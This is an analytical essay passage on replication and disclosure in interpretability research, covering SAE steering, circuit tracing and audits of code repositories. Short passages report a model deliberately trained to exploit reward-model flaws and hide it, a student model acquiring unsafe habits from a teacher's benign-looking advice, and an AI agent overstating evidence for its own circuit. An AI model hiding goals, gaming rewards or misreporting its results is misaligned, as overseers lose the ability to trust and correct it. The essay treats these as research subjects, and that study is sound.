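The website is still a proposal. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on active users, whom they have yet to recruit. Parts of the plan also seem too ambitious, such as using language models to assess the evidence for each claim, because researchers would have to check those assessments too. A simple public list of replications and corrections would provide much of the benefit.

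### Freedom, false assurance and time

Some researchers worry that formal standards would come too early and discourage exploration. Lan and colleagues reply that standards should be minimal and open to revision, and that general techniques such as steering and patching will probably last even as the details change. Lin and Liu would exempt papers that make no causal claims. Asking researchers to describe the experiments they ran also does not restrict exploration the way telling them which experiments to run would.

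The worry is more justified for informal notes, because Anthropic might stop publishing its lab-meeting-style updates if each needed a full set of files. The standard should therefore depend on how the company uses a result. A tip about learning rates needs little documentation, but if a system card cites an interpretability test as evidence of safety, the company should document that test thoroughly.

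Checklists can also give false assurance, as both groups of authors accept. The study in the heart-attack example was well documented and still wrong, and authors can fill a section on assumptions with empty phrases. Requiring specific facts reduces this risk. Anyone can tick a box saying they chose examples fairly, but if a paper reports that steering worked for 7 of 80 features, readers can evaluate that result and later teams can compare their own with it.

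Disclosure takes time, but how much depends on what is disclosed. Cleaning up internal software can take an engineer weeks, while copying a learning rate from a configuration file takes minutes. NeurIPS accepts detailed instructions in place of code, so a company can start with the details that are quickest to share. Counting failed attempts is also quick if the team does it during the project. Companies should weigh the time disclosure takes against the time outside groups would otherwise lose searching for missing values.

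### Details a company could safely disclose

The following list is an inference from the arguments of NeurIPS and the critics above, and from the earlier calculations of what different numbers would reveal about a closed model. Neither NeurIPS nor any of the critics has proposed it.

- The number of features, prompts or other cases the team tried, how many failed, and how it chose the ones it presents.
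- The exact prompts, sampling settings, judge and scoring rubric, except where a prompt elicits dangerous content or belongs to a safety test still in use.
- For steering, whether the team clamped the feature or added to it, the strength as a multiple of the feature's highest activity, and the public texts on which the team measured that maximum.
- For each SAE, the normalisation rule, sparsity coefficient, learning rate, batch size, number of training steps, average number of active features and share of dead features. The company should hold back the training compute, including hardware and running time, and any curve relating compute to these settings. It should give the reconstruction error only as a share of the variance.
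- The relative depth of the layer, such as "halfway through the model", and the point within the layer where the team recorded activations.
- The names and proportions of any public datasets, and the true token boundaries in the examples shown.
- Whether the claim is causal, what it assumes, what result would count against it, and which other models the team expects it to apply to.
- The results of any comparisons with simpler methods, including those in which the simpler method did better.

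## What happened when outsiders tried to replicate

Outside teams have repeated the methods of Anthropic's best-known interpretability studies, and missing details rarely stopped them. But they worked on other models, so they tested the methods but not the findings about Claude. When their results were disappointing, the cause was often something Anthropic had already disclosed or couldn't have known.

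The earliest attempt went smoothly. Neel Nanda replicated the dictionary-learning study by Bricken and colleagues within weeks of its publication in October 2023. He didn't have Anthropic's code or model, but he applied its detailed recipe to a public one-layer model and also found interpretable features. The recipe had gaps, such as advice on learning rates that gave no specific values, but trying several values is practical on a model that small.

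### Circuit tracing on small open models

The circuit-tracing papers of March 2025 were harder to replicate, because a cross-layer transcoder takes far more engineering than a small SAE. Less than three months later, the start-up Goodfire published its attempt, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025). Goodfire trained transcoders on GPT-2 Small and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which a number above 11 would sensibly complete. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues had worked out part of the mechanism by finding neurons that suppress years before the one in the prompt and promote later years. Goodfire could therefore compare its results with an independent answer, which nobody has for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

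Goodfire largely followed Anthropic's published method and wrote its own code for building and pruning the graph. It used 589,824 features and 100 million tokens of public web text, while Haiku's transcoder had about 50 times as many features and 160 times as much training data. Goodfire also replaced Anthropic's activation function, which switches a feature off below a learned threshold, with a simpler one that sets negative values to zero. On average, 79 features were active per token, and the transcoders reached 59% token accuracy, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results.

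To see what a feature does, the team calculated how strongly it pushes the model towards each possible year t:

A(t) = a (Σᵢ dᵢ) · uₜ

Here, a is the feature's activity, dᵢ is the direction the feature adds at layer i, and uₜ is the direction that raises the score of year t. The sum runs over the feature's own layer and all later ones. Goodfire repeated the calculation for about 100 starting years.

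The most influential features did promote large numbers, but they didn't behave like the neurons from 2023. The top feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would push the model towards 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another had an effect only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. The team also found features that responded to whether a number was odd or even, which doesn't help decide which of two years is later.

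This mismatch is probably due to a difference in method. Hanna and colleagues chose neurons by combining statistics from many prompts, whereas Goodfire followed Anthropic and chose features from the graph of a single prompt. A feature that matters only for wars beginning in 1750 would not have appeared in that graph. Training for sparsity also favors narrow features. Goodfire adds that its calculation measures each feature alone, although features act together in the model. Secrecy can't explain the mismatch, because both teams studied GPT-2 Small, whose weights are public.

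In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reported in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. When Gemma 2 2B completed "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", for example, features for Texas became active before features that promote "Austin", though there were also shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. The models were much smaller than Haiku, so their behaviours were often less interesting. In many cases, so much of the computation ended up in the error terms that the researchers couldn't trace the important circuits.

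The outside researchers also found a discrepancy with earlier evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Circuit tracing of the same task instead produced features that work like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of inputs. A transcoder can match a model's output on every prompt and still break up the structure that the model uses. Two teams with identical settings would both get the lookup table, so their agreement would not show whether it is the right description.

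Agreement between different methods is more convincing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) revisits Anthropic's task of naming the capital of the state that a given city is in, but traces the model's own neurons instead of using a transcoder. If the intermediate step of identifying the state appears in both kinds of analysis, it is less likely to be an artefact of either.

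### What the circuit tracers had to work out

A full list of settings would have reduced some of the replicators' difficulties. The penalty coefficient, the constant inside the tanh curve and the learning rate affect one another, and a bad combination can leave a transcoder with many dead features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that the usual remedy, an extra penalty on inactive features, can appear to work when it hasn't, because it may keep features active that contribute nothing useful. They recommend the TopK design to teams that want less tuning.

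Other difficulties came from the new models, so no disclosure about Haiku would have helped. GPT-2 has unusually large activations on the first token of a text, which distorted the evaluation. The researchers had to add an extra token at the start of each prompt and exclude it from the analysis.

Hardware was a bigger obstacle for some groups. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, each with 2,048 activations going into the multilayer perceptron and 2,048 coming out. At two bytes per activation, a billion tokens take up

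16 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 × 10⁹ ≈ 131 terabytes

which matches the figure of over 130 terabytes in *The Circuits Research Landscape*. Most researchers can't store that much, so they keep a smaller buffer and refill it as they go. The collaborators also tried training without shuffling the data. Training became less stable, but the final performance hardly changed. Anthropic had built elaborate software for shuffling, and a replicator who read about it could easily have assumed that it was essential.

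The collaborators documented a failed idea in enough detail for other teams to avoid repeating it. They fine-tuned a set of transcoders so that the model's predictions would change less when the transcoders replaced its perceptrons. The measured difference in predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, the share of influence in the graph that comes from the input rather than from errors, worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. The collaborators suggest trying a different weighting.

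These successes are weaker evidence than they seem that Anthropic's written descriptions were enough to replicate the method. Anthropic researchers took part in the collaboration, and according to Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, Anthropic also spent significant time helping other organisations understand and properly implement the method. Nobody knows how many of them would have got stuck without that help.

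### Rebuilding a model with a hidden goal

In Anthropic's auditing game of March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it. Outsiders couldn't examine that model afterwards. In December 2025, a group that included Anthropic researchers released a replication based on Llama 3.3 70B. The new model exploits flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and hides that it does so.

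This was hardly an outside attempt, but it solves the problem of not having the original Claude model, which a longer list of settings would not. Researchers can test whether a technique can expose hidden goals by using any model with a planted goal, provided the goal is realistic enough. They can't use a substitute model to test a claim about what Claude itself contains, such as the features in the Sonnet study.

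### Steering Llama with open SAEs

The most sceptical replication is of the Sonnet study. In January 2026, about 20 months after the study appeared, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested its two main claims, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that researchers can use those features to steer a model. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with one for each of the model's 32 layers. Each SAE has 32,768 features, while Anthropic's largest had 1,024 times as many. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

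Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. They wrote sentences for each of the four levels of relevance in Anthropic's rubric, and the feature's activity rose from one level to the next. Steering also worked. Given "My favorite drink is", the unmodified model wrote about margaritas, but it wrote about coffee when they strengthened the feature.

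Many other features didn't match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the team suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. A "Morocco" feature was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and a feature supposedly about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

Layer 18 alone had five features with labels about coffee. The team chose ten terms to fit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded to each set. If the labels had been accurate, each feature should have responded most strongly to its own terms, at least relative to the others. That happened for two of the five sets. Picking features at random would match one set on average.

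Steering was also unpredictable. At a strength of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at 5 but tea at 6, and the text began to break down at 8. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and stronger steering didn't change it to a pigeon. Steering tended to make the output chaotic when applied in early layers and to have little effect in late ones.

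#### Why the steering was fragile

Part of the fragility may come from the units. Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of a feature's highest activity, while the appendix of the Llama study describes multiplying the feature's direction by the coefficient. If one feature has a maximum activity of 1 and another has a maximum of 20, a coefficient of 5 is five times the maximum for the first but a quarter of it for the second. Ronge and colleagues found that coffee features have higher activity in deeper layers, so the same coefficient is probably a much larger push, relative to the feature's maximum, in early layers than in late ones. This could explain some of the chaos in early layers and the weak effects in late ones. The mismatch in units wasn't due to secrecy, since Anthropic had published its own.

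The Llama study also has a gap of its own. Its main text describes adding to the feature's output that same output multiplied by the coefficient s. In the notation used earlier, the two descriptions are

x′ = x + s fᵢ(x) dᵢ (main text)

x′ = x + s dᵢ (appendix)

In the main text's version, steering does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive, but in the appendix's version it has the same strength on every token. The coffee feature probably wasn't active on "My favorite drink is", so the appendix is more likely to be right, but someone repeating the experiment would have to check. The study was independent, used an open model and public SAEs, and included a table of settings, so commercial secrecy is not the only reason that descriptions are incomplete.

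Chance may explain some of the odd outputs. The team fixed the random seed and showed one 70-token continuation for each steering strength, at a temperature that leaves some randomness in the choice of words. If Llama would name soccer in one of every five answers without steering, a single answer about soccer is weak evidence that the tennis feature caused it. Running each setting with 50 seeds would have shown whether steering made soccer more likely.

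The mislabelled features may be partly due to the small size of the SAEs, since a larger SAE might have separate features for "coffee" and "coffin". Differences between Llama and Sonnet may also contribute. Units and chance don't explain the mislabelling.

Other evidence also suggests that the original effect was less dependable than its best examples implied. In later work on 29 features, Anthropic found a "sweet spot" for steering and warned that a feature's label doesn't reliably predict how steering will change the output. Ronge and colleagues point out that Anthropic established the sweet spot by measuring whether the model could still answer test questions. A feature that did nothing would pass that test. In May 2026, Anthropic published an informal note on predicting from features' downstream connections which ones will steer a model, which suggests that some well-labelled features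 don't.

The best explanation for the Llama team's steering failures is probably a mismatch between what activates a feature and how the feature affects later layers, which can occur in any model. More complete settings from Anthropic would have helped the team little, but if Anthropic had reported how many Sonnet features failed to steer, the team could have judged whether its own failures were unusual.

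### The dispute over readable neurons

Researchers developed SAEs because they believed a model's own neurons were too confusing to study directly. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged this belief on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence. The best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes.

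In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with smaller related ones, and that about 7% have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A neuron in such a model multiplies two numbers, and its activity is

h = s(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the input and g and u are lists of weights. The function s, known as the gate, is near zero when g · x is very negative and close to g · x when it is large. The neuron then adds h times a fixed direction w to the residual stream. Because u · x can be positive or negative, the neuron can push the model towards w or away from it, and these are its two poles.

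Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated.

The comparison with earlier work also needs care. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL when he worked at OpenAI in 2023. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sample's margin of error, about four percentage points, is too small to explain the increase, but "one main meaning" may be an easier standard than the one he used in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), praises the work but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

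Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the examples still have unrelated meanings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that one meaning may not fully describe a neuron, since a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role in combination with another neuron. Even on Cammarata's figures, about 92,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would lack one main meaning.

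Goodfire followed the essay 26 days later with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the circuits around a neuron into "modes" and tests whether written descriptions predict when the neuron is active. The team also released a public atlas for looking up neurons. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare tornado mode. It would probably count as a success if a neuron only needs a main job, but not if it needs a single meaning.

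The paper also compares neurons with random directions. This control matters because people and language models can find a theme in almost any set of examples. In Anthropic's 2023 study, labels for features of a model with random weights scored higher than those for features of the trained model.

Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in the company's fellowship programme, published related work on 23 November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to the output and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to two unrelated topics, the authorship of the Gospels and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but promotes the token "John" in both.

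Shone and Dunlap's result is encouraging for Cammarata, but it doesn't replicate his 90% figure. A neuron that added a different unrelated concept on each of five occasions, but never two at once, would pass their test and fail his. A direct replication would take a new random sample of poles from Qwen3-32B and have other people judge them by a rule written down beforehand. The model's weights are public, so this wouldn't require any company's permission.

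In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap test whether neurons are useful, which avoids some of the argument about definitions. They report that selected neurons in open-weight models generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. If neurons do as well as SAE features on such tasks, replicators will have less to guess, because everyone who downloads a model gets the same neurons and no one needs to know the settings used to train an SAE.

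### Released code and the incentive to replicate

| Original work | Who repeated it | Delay | Code or help from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer SAE study | Nanda | Weeks | No training code |
| Circuit tracing | Goodfire | Under 3 months | Graph viewer and pseudocode |
| Circuit tracing | Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues | About 4 months | Library and direct help |
| Auditing game | Group including Anthropic researchers | 9 months | Direct participation |
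| Sonnet SAE study | Ronge and colleagues | About 20 months | None for the SAEs; public ones from another group |

Teams without Anthropic's code still obtained the basic results, so withholding the code doesn't prevent replication on another model. But the table can't show how often the missing code discourages people, because nobody counts unpublished attempts, and a team that gives up after two months of dead features is unlikely to publish anything.

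Releasing code clearly let more people try a method. By August 2025, users had generated over 7,000 circuit-tracing graphs on Neuronpedia, many presumably without training a transcoder or renting a processor. Anthropic had also published graphs that it hadn't yet analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them. The circuit-tracer library now covers models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Neuronpedia says a later version can work with any model in Transformers, a widely used software library, if the user does some preparation first.

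People who use the same library share its mistakes. Goodfire's reimplementation was a better test of whether Anthropic had described its method correctly, because a misprint in the pseudocode would probably have caused trouble. Both kinds of work are useful, but fewer people do exact reimplementations, which can take months and often confirm a result that people already believed.

A study that relies on a hosted tool rather than downloadable sparse autoencoders may also become impossible to repeat if the tool is withdrawn, even if the underlying model is still public. Goodfire once offered a website and API for steering Llama 3, but both were deprecated by February 2026, according to an update to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

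Most of the replicators had reasons beyond replication to do the work. Goodfire sells interpretability, and Decode runs the website where people use the tools. The Anthropic Fellows built the library as a research project. These teams benefit when a method works, so they have less reason to search for cases where it fails. Ronge and colleagues came from a school of philosophy and a university division of humanities and social sciences. They looked for failures, but they acknowledge that they lacked the resources to be exhaustive or even properly representative.

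Some outsiders have little to gain from replicating a paper. A replication seldom earns as much credit as a new method, and a failed one can lead to a long argument about whose mistake it was. Second Look Research's 2026 fellowship and the new conference track at NeurIPS offer other ways into the work. AI agents may also make routine reimplementation easier.

Replication also gets harder with time, because the original researchers move on. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had shifted substantially over the past year, from its long-term programme of breaking models down into interpretable parts to research that could help with safety in the next 6 to 18 months. The team may therefore never return to the questions that the replications raised about SAEs and transcoders, and the people who remember the unpublished settings will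 be working on something else.

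## Whether full disclosure would make results reliable

If Anthropic had released everything behind its sparse autoencoder (SAE) studies, replicators would have had to guess much less. But full disclosure wouldn't guarantee that the code runs or that the researchers interpreted their results correctly.

### What goes wrong in public repositories

Reviewers rarely have time to run the code that comes with a paper. To find out what they miss, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an automated reviewer based on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research that came with code (*The Story is Not the Science*, 2026).

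AI agents produced 20 of the 30 repositories. Ten of those were attempts to replicate published findings, such as how GPT-2 predicts that a war ended after the year it began, and ten investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten came from studies by human researchers.

MechEvalAgent reads the report, runs the code, and has the same language model repeat the experiment in a fresh session without seeing the report. It then fills in a pass-or-fail checklist covering coherence (for instance, whether the conclusions match the results), reproducibility, and whether the findings extend to new inputs or models. Three of the paper's authors used the same checklist, with one author judging each project, and took an average of 2.2 hours per project.

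Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the human judges found, plus 51 they missed. It agreed with the judges on more than 80% of checks. Agreement averaged only about 45% for versions that could read only the report, or could see the code but not run it.

Some of the repositories were incomplete or broken. One study by human researchers reports training probes (small classifiers that read information from activations) and testing its method against attacks, but its repository has no code for either. Another repository contains a notebook that won't open because of a formatting error. The researchers could have caught both problems by rerunning their work from a fresh copy of the repository.

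Running the code also revealed choices that the reports left out. An agent studying how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, and MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The report didn't mention that the original code had used only the first 20 examples, and the human judge missed the omission.

In other cases, nothing was missing and the conclusion was still wrong. One agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance, a contradiction anyone could have seen by comparing the number with the conclusion.

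The headline percentages probably make the research look worse than it was. The reproducibility checks cover redundant or irrelevant code, which has little to do with whether a result repeats. MechEvalAgent and the human judges agreed on redundancy in only 30% to 40% of cases. A project also failed a check if any of three runs marked it as a failure. If each of the 11 reproducibility checks had a 5% chance of wrongly failing in each run, independently of the others, a faultless project would have an 82% chance of at least one failure. When Bai and colleagues counted only failures that appeared in at least two runs, agreement with the judges rose to 89.4%, but the most common kinds of failure stayed the same.

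Missing statistics account for the 80% failure rate on coherence. All 20 agent-made projects and four of the ten human ones, 24 of 30 in total, failed the check for error bars or similar measures of uncertainty. Every project that failed on coherence therefore apparently failed this check.

The number of extra failures is also uncertain. The main text gives 51, but averages in the appendix add up to 4.57 per project, or about 137 in total, perhaps because the appendix covers all three runs. Each check has only two possible answers, so 45% agreement is no better than guessing. The restricted versions tended to mark a failure when they couldn't verify something, so the comparison doesn't show how well a careful human reader would do without running the code.

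Two thirds of the projects came from AI agents, which limits what the study can show about human research. However, the human repositories did only slightly better, passing 78.9% of checks compared with about 75% for the agents' work. More seriously, the human judges had designed the system they were evaluating. Having at least two independent judges for each project would make the agreement figures more convincing.

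### Two explanations of the same network

A result can also reproduce perfectly and still mislead. In their call for better auditing, Lan and colleagues cite two conflicting papers, both of which studied small networks that anyone can train.

The networks learn to combine permutations, or reorderings, of five items. A network receives two permutations, x and y, and has to name the permutation z that has the same effect as y followed by x. There are 120 permutations and therefore 14,400 pairs. Each network has one hidden layer and gives each possible answer the score

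score(z) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

where i runs over the neurons and the network learns the values of c, u, l and r.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation as a matrix ρ, so that ρ(x)ρ(y) is the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and scores each answer z by

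tr( ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z⁻¹) )

where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z and tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. In the simplest kind of permutation matrix, the trace counts the items that stay in place. If z is correct, undoing it puts all five items back and the trace is 5. For any other answer it is at most 3. The networks use more compact matrices, but the principle is the same.

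Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same setup and found something different. Each neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values. In one of their examples, a neuron helps determine whether the combined permutation moves item 5 to place 1. Suppose that y moves item 5 to place j, and x moves whatever is in place k to place 1. Item 5 ends up in place 1 only if j and k are the same. The neuron uses these values:

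| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l(x), if k is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| r(y), if j is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum l(x) + r(y) is zero only if j = k. The neuron outputs zero whenever the sum is zero or negative, which happens for 15 of the 25 combinations of j and k, although only five are matches. A second neuron with the signs reversed solves this, because both neurons output zero only for the five matches. With 25 such tests, one for each item and place, the network can identify the whole permutation. Stander and colleagues called this a coset circuit because all the permutations that move item 5 to place 1 form a coset.

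They tested their explanation by changing the networks. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 1% when they swapped the values for x and y, and to zero when they reversed the signs of only one set. Reversing the signs of both sets made no difference, as they had predicted. Replacing max(0, s) with the absolute value of s, which computes in one step what a neuron and its partner compute together, kept accuracy at 100% and reduced the loss.

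Stander and colleagues agreed that the scores correlate with the trace, but they attributed the correlation to the network counting how many cosets the correct answer and the candidate share. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. More disclosure would have done little to settle the dispute, because both teams could already examine every weight and test every possible input.

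Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the two earlier explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks on the same task and found that all of them had the properties both earlier groups had observed in individual neurons. The earlier explanations had missed how the neurons work together.

Wu and colleagues noticed that the networks use small sets of vectors that the matrices merely swap around. One such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors b and b′ from the set, with these weights:

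l(x) = bᵀ ρ(x) a

r(y) = −aᵀ ρ(y) b′

u(z) = −bᵀ ρ(z) b′

The vector a is the same for every pair. The weights come from the entries of a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues found. But because ρ(x) only swaps the five vectors with one another, l(x) can take at most five values, as in the coset account.

This explanation also solved the puzzle of why networks in the 2023 study learned one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The common type needs only five vectors, and therefore 5² = 25 neurons, while the rarer type needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons.

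Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. They built an idealised network that followed the explanation exactly and calculated the margin by which the correct answer's score exceeded the others. They then calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin was larger than this limit, the real network had to answer correctly.

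| Basis for the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not given |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% average is misleading because the guarantee was near 100% for about half of the networks and zero for the rest. Many of the latter deviated from the explanation, for example because the vector a varied between neurons. The reconciliation therefore covers only about half of the 100 networks, although all had the same design and task.

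The coset explanation's score of zero doesn't prove it wrong, because the proof uses the worst case for anything an explanation doesn't specify. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset explanation couldn't describe, and got results in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, passing them was weak evidence for it.

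Disclosure helped to resolve the dispute by making it possible to investigate. Wu and colleagues could train new networks with little compute and look for structure that both earlier groups had overlooked. Explaining the disagreement still took another 10 months and a new idea.

### When several explanations fit

The two accounts of the permutation networks turned out to be partial descriptions of the same thing. In other cases, there may be no single right explanation. Lan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, who argue that explanations of networks may be fundamentally "non-identifiable", meaning that several circuits match the same behaviour equally well.

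Researchers can share their code and reproduce one another's results without agreeing on the mechanism. Suppose that a model answers "Paris" whenever its components contribute at least 3 points of support, and that components A and B each contribute 4. A researcher who keeps only A gets the right answer and concludes that A is the circuit. Another keeps only B and concludes that B is. Both circuits could pass a test that Lan and colleagues describe, in which removing any part of a proposed circuit must make it match the model less well. A third researcher removes A from the full model and finds that the answer doesn't change, which suggests that A is unnecessary.

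In this example, removing A and B together would reveal the redundancy, but real models have too many components for researchers to test every combination. A team can still say that it has found a circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour, without claiming that it is the only one.

The random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, adds another source of variation. Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks to add numbers modulo 113, like hours on a clock with 113 hours. These networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Four runs that differed in their seed used these frequencies:

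| Run | Main frequencies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

All four networks had a loss below 0.0000004 on new problems, but frequency 56 is the only one that appears in two of them. With a different seed, it would still have been true that such networks use a handful of frequencies, but not that they use frequency 16.

An SAE's features can also depend on the seed, even if the model it is trained on stays the same. One SAE could have a single feature for coffee, whose direction has length one. Another could have two features with that same direction, one active on English text and one on Japanese. On any given token, the total activity and the reconstruction would be the same in both SAEs, so the loss would be too. The only reason for training to prefer the single feature is that the split uses up a feature that could have represented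 something else.

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data with different seeds. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features across seeds. SAEs with the standard penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, which counts against the TopK design even though it needs less tuning.

Publishing the seed, or the SAE itself, would let outsiders find the same features. But if most of those features would have been different with another seed, they are partly a product of the SAE's training. They may still be useful for steering or for detecting harmful text, but they can't provide a complete list of the concepts the model uses, and a feature's absence is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

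### Starting from the claim alone

Another way to test a finding is to ignore the original code and settings. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave three AI systems only the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers. The systems were Claude Code, an earlier automated researcher called AI Scientist, and the group's own system, Mechanist, which has a library of 32 interpretability methods. All three had to design and run their own experiments without access to the papers or their repositories.

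Three human experts and two language models graded the attempts on their use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. The experts' average scores for Mechanist ranged from 83.3% for design to 92.2% for execution. Mechanist scored higher than both other systems in all four areas, though the gaps were smaller in the language models' grades than in the experts'.

These scores measure how well the systems conducted the experiments, not how many of the 16 claims held up. An attempt that contradicted the original paper could still score well if the system plausibly explained the difference. So the test is evidence that AI systems can do much of the work of replication, but it provides little evidence about how reliable interpretability papers are.

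The design could answer that question if Wang and colleagues also reported the outcome for each claim. A successful attempt would be strong evidence, because the finding would have held with new prompts, code and settings, and nobody could attribute it to an undisclosed choice by the original team. A failed attempt would be harder to interpret. For example, the Llama 3.1 steering study showed that a feature can seem to do nothing at one strength and work at another. In one steering experiment, Claude Code used a fixed strength, whereas Mechanist adjusted the strength on separate data.

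A fair test would also have to prevent the systems from looking up the answers. Mechanist draws on a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies, so the test would require removing the 16 papers and any follow-ups that report the same findings.

Wang and colleagues' paper contradicts itself on a detail that a replicator would need. It reports that a model can pick up unsafe habits from another model's safe-looking laboratory advice. After fine-tuning on such advice from an unsafe "teacher", a "student" model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% when the teacher was an ordinary model. The main text names the teacher as Qwen3.5-9B, the same model as the student, but the appendix names it as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Earlier experiments of this kind used a teacher and student with the same starting model, so the teacher's identity affects how to interpret the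 result. The code that ran the experiment should show which model was used, which is a good reason to release it.

### Which norms carry over and what to add

The usual norms of reproducible computing largely apply to the study of model internals. They mostly protect against missing materials and errors in carrying out an analysis. Interpretability researchers also need to know whether their method would find the same mechanism again, and whether it would find an apparent mechanism where none exists. The additions below are an inference from the cases above and the guidelines Lan and colleagues suggest.

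| Usual norm | Addition for model internals |
|---|---|
| Release the code, data and model, and test them from a fresh copy | Release the trained SAE or transcoder, because retraining may produce different features |
| Report how much results vary between runs | Repeat the whole analysis with new seeds and report how often the same mechanism appears |
| Compare the method with existing ones | Run it on a null baseline, such as a model with random weights |
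| Describe how the team selected its data | State the rule for selecting features or circuits before the search, and report how many candidates failed |
| Test on new inputs | Test on further models, and state in what sense the mechanism should recur |
| Show that the evidence supports the conclusion | Name a rival explanation and run a test for which it predicts a different result |

Researchers can retrain a small network with several random seeds, but no company will train a large commercial model several times for one paper. Teams can at least retrain the SAE, or train several smaller ones if the original was very expensive. A few runs can show that a feature is unstable, but they can't establish that it is stable. If a feature appears in three out of three runs, its true rate of appearance could still be as low as 37% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If it appears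 in ten out of ten, the lower limit is 74%.

Null baselines can take much less work. To test a circuit, a team can compare the damage from removing it with the damage from removing the same number of randomly chosen components. One AI agent that Bai and colleagues evaluated claimed to have found a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions. Removing this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, so the agent had good reason to doubt its claim before writing it up.

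A stated selection rule matters most when the search is large. If a team examines 1,000 features and each has a 1% chance of looking meaningful by accident, it should expect ten to look meaningful even if none are. The team can still explore one set of examples freely, then write down its rule and apply it to another set.

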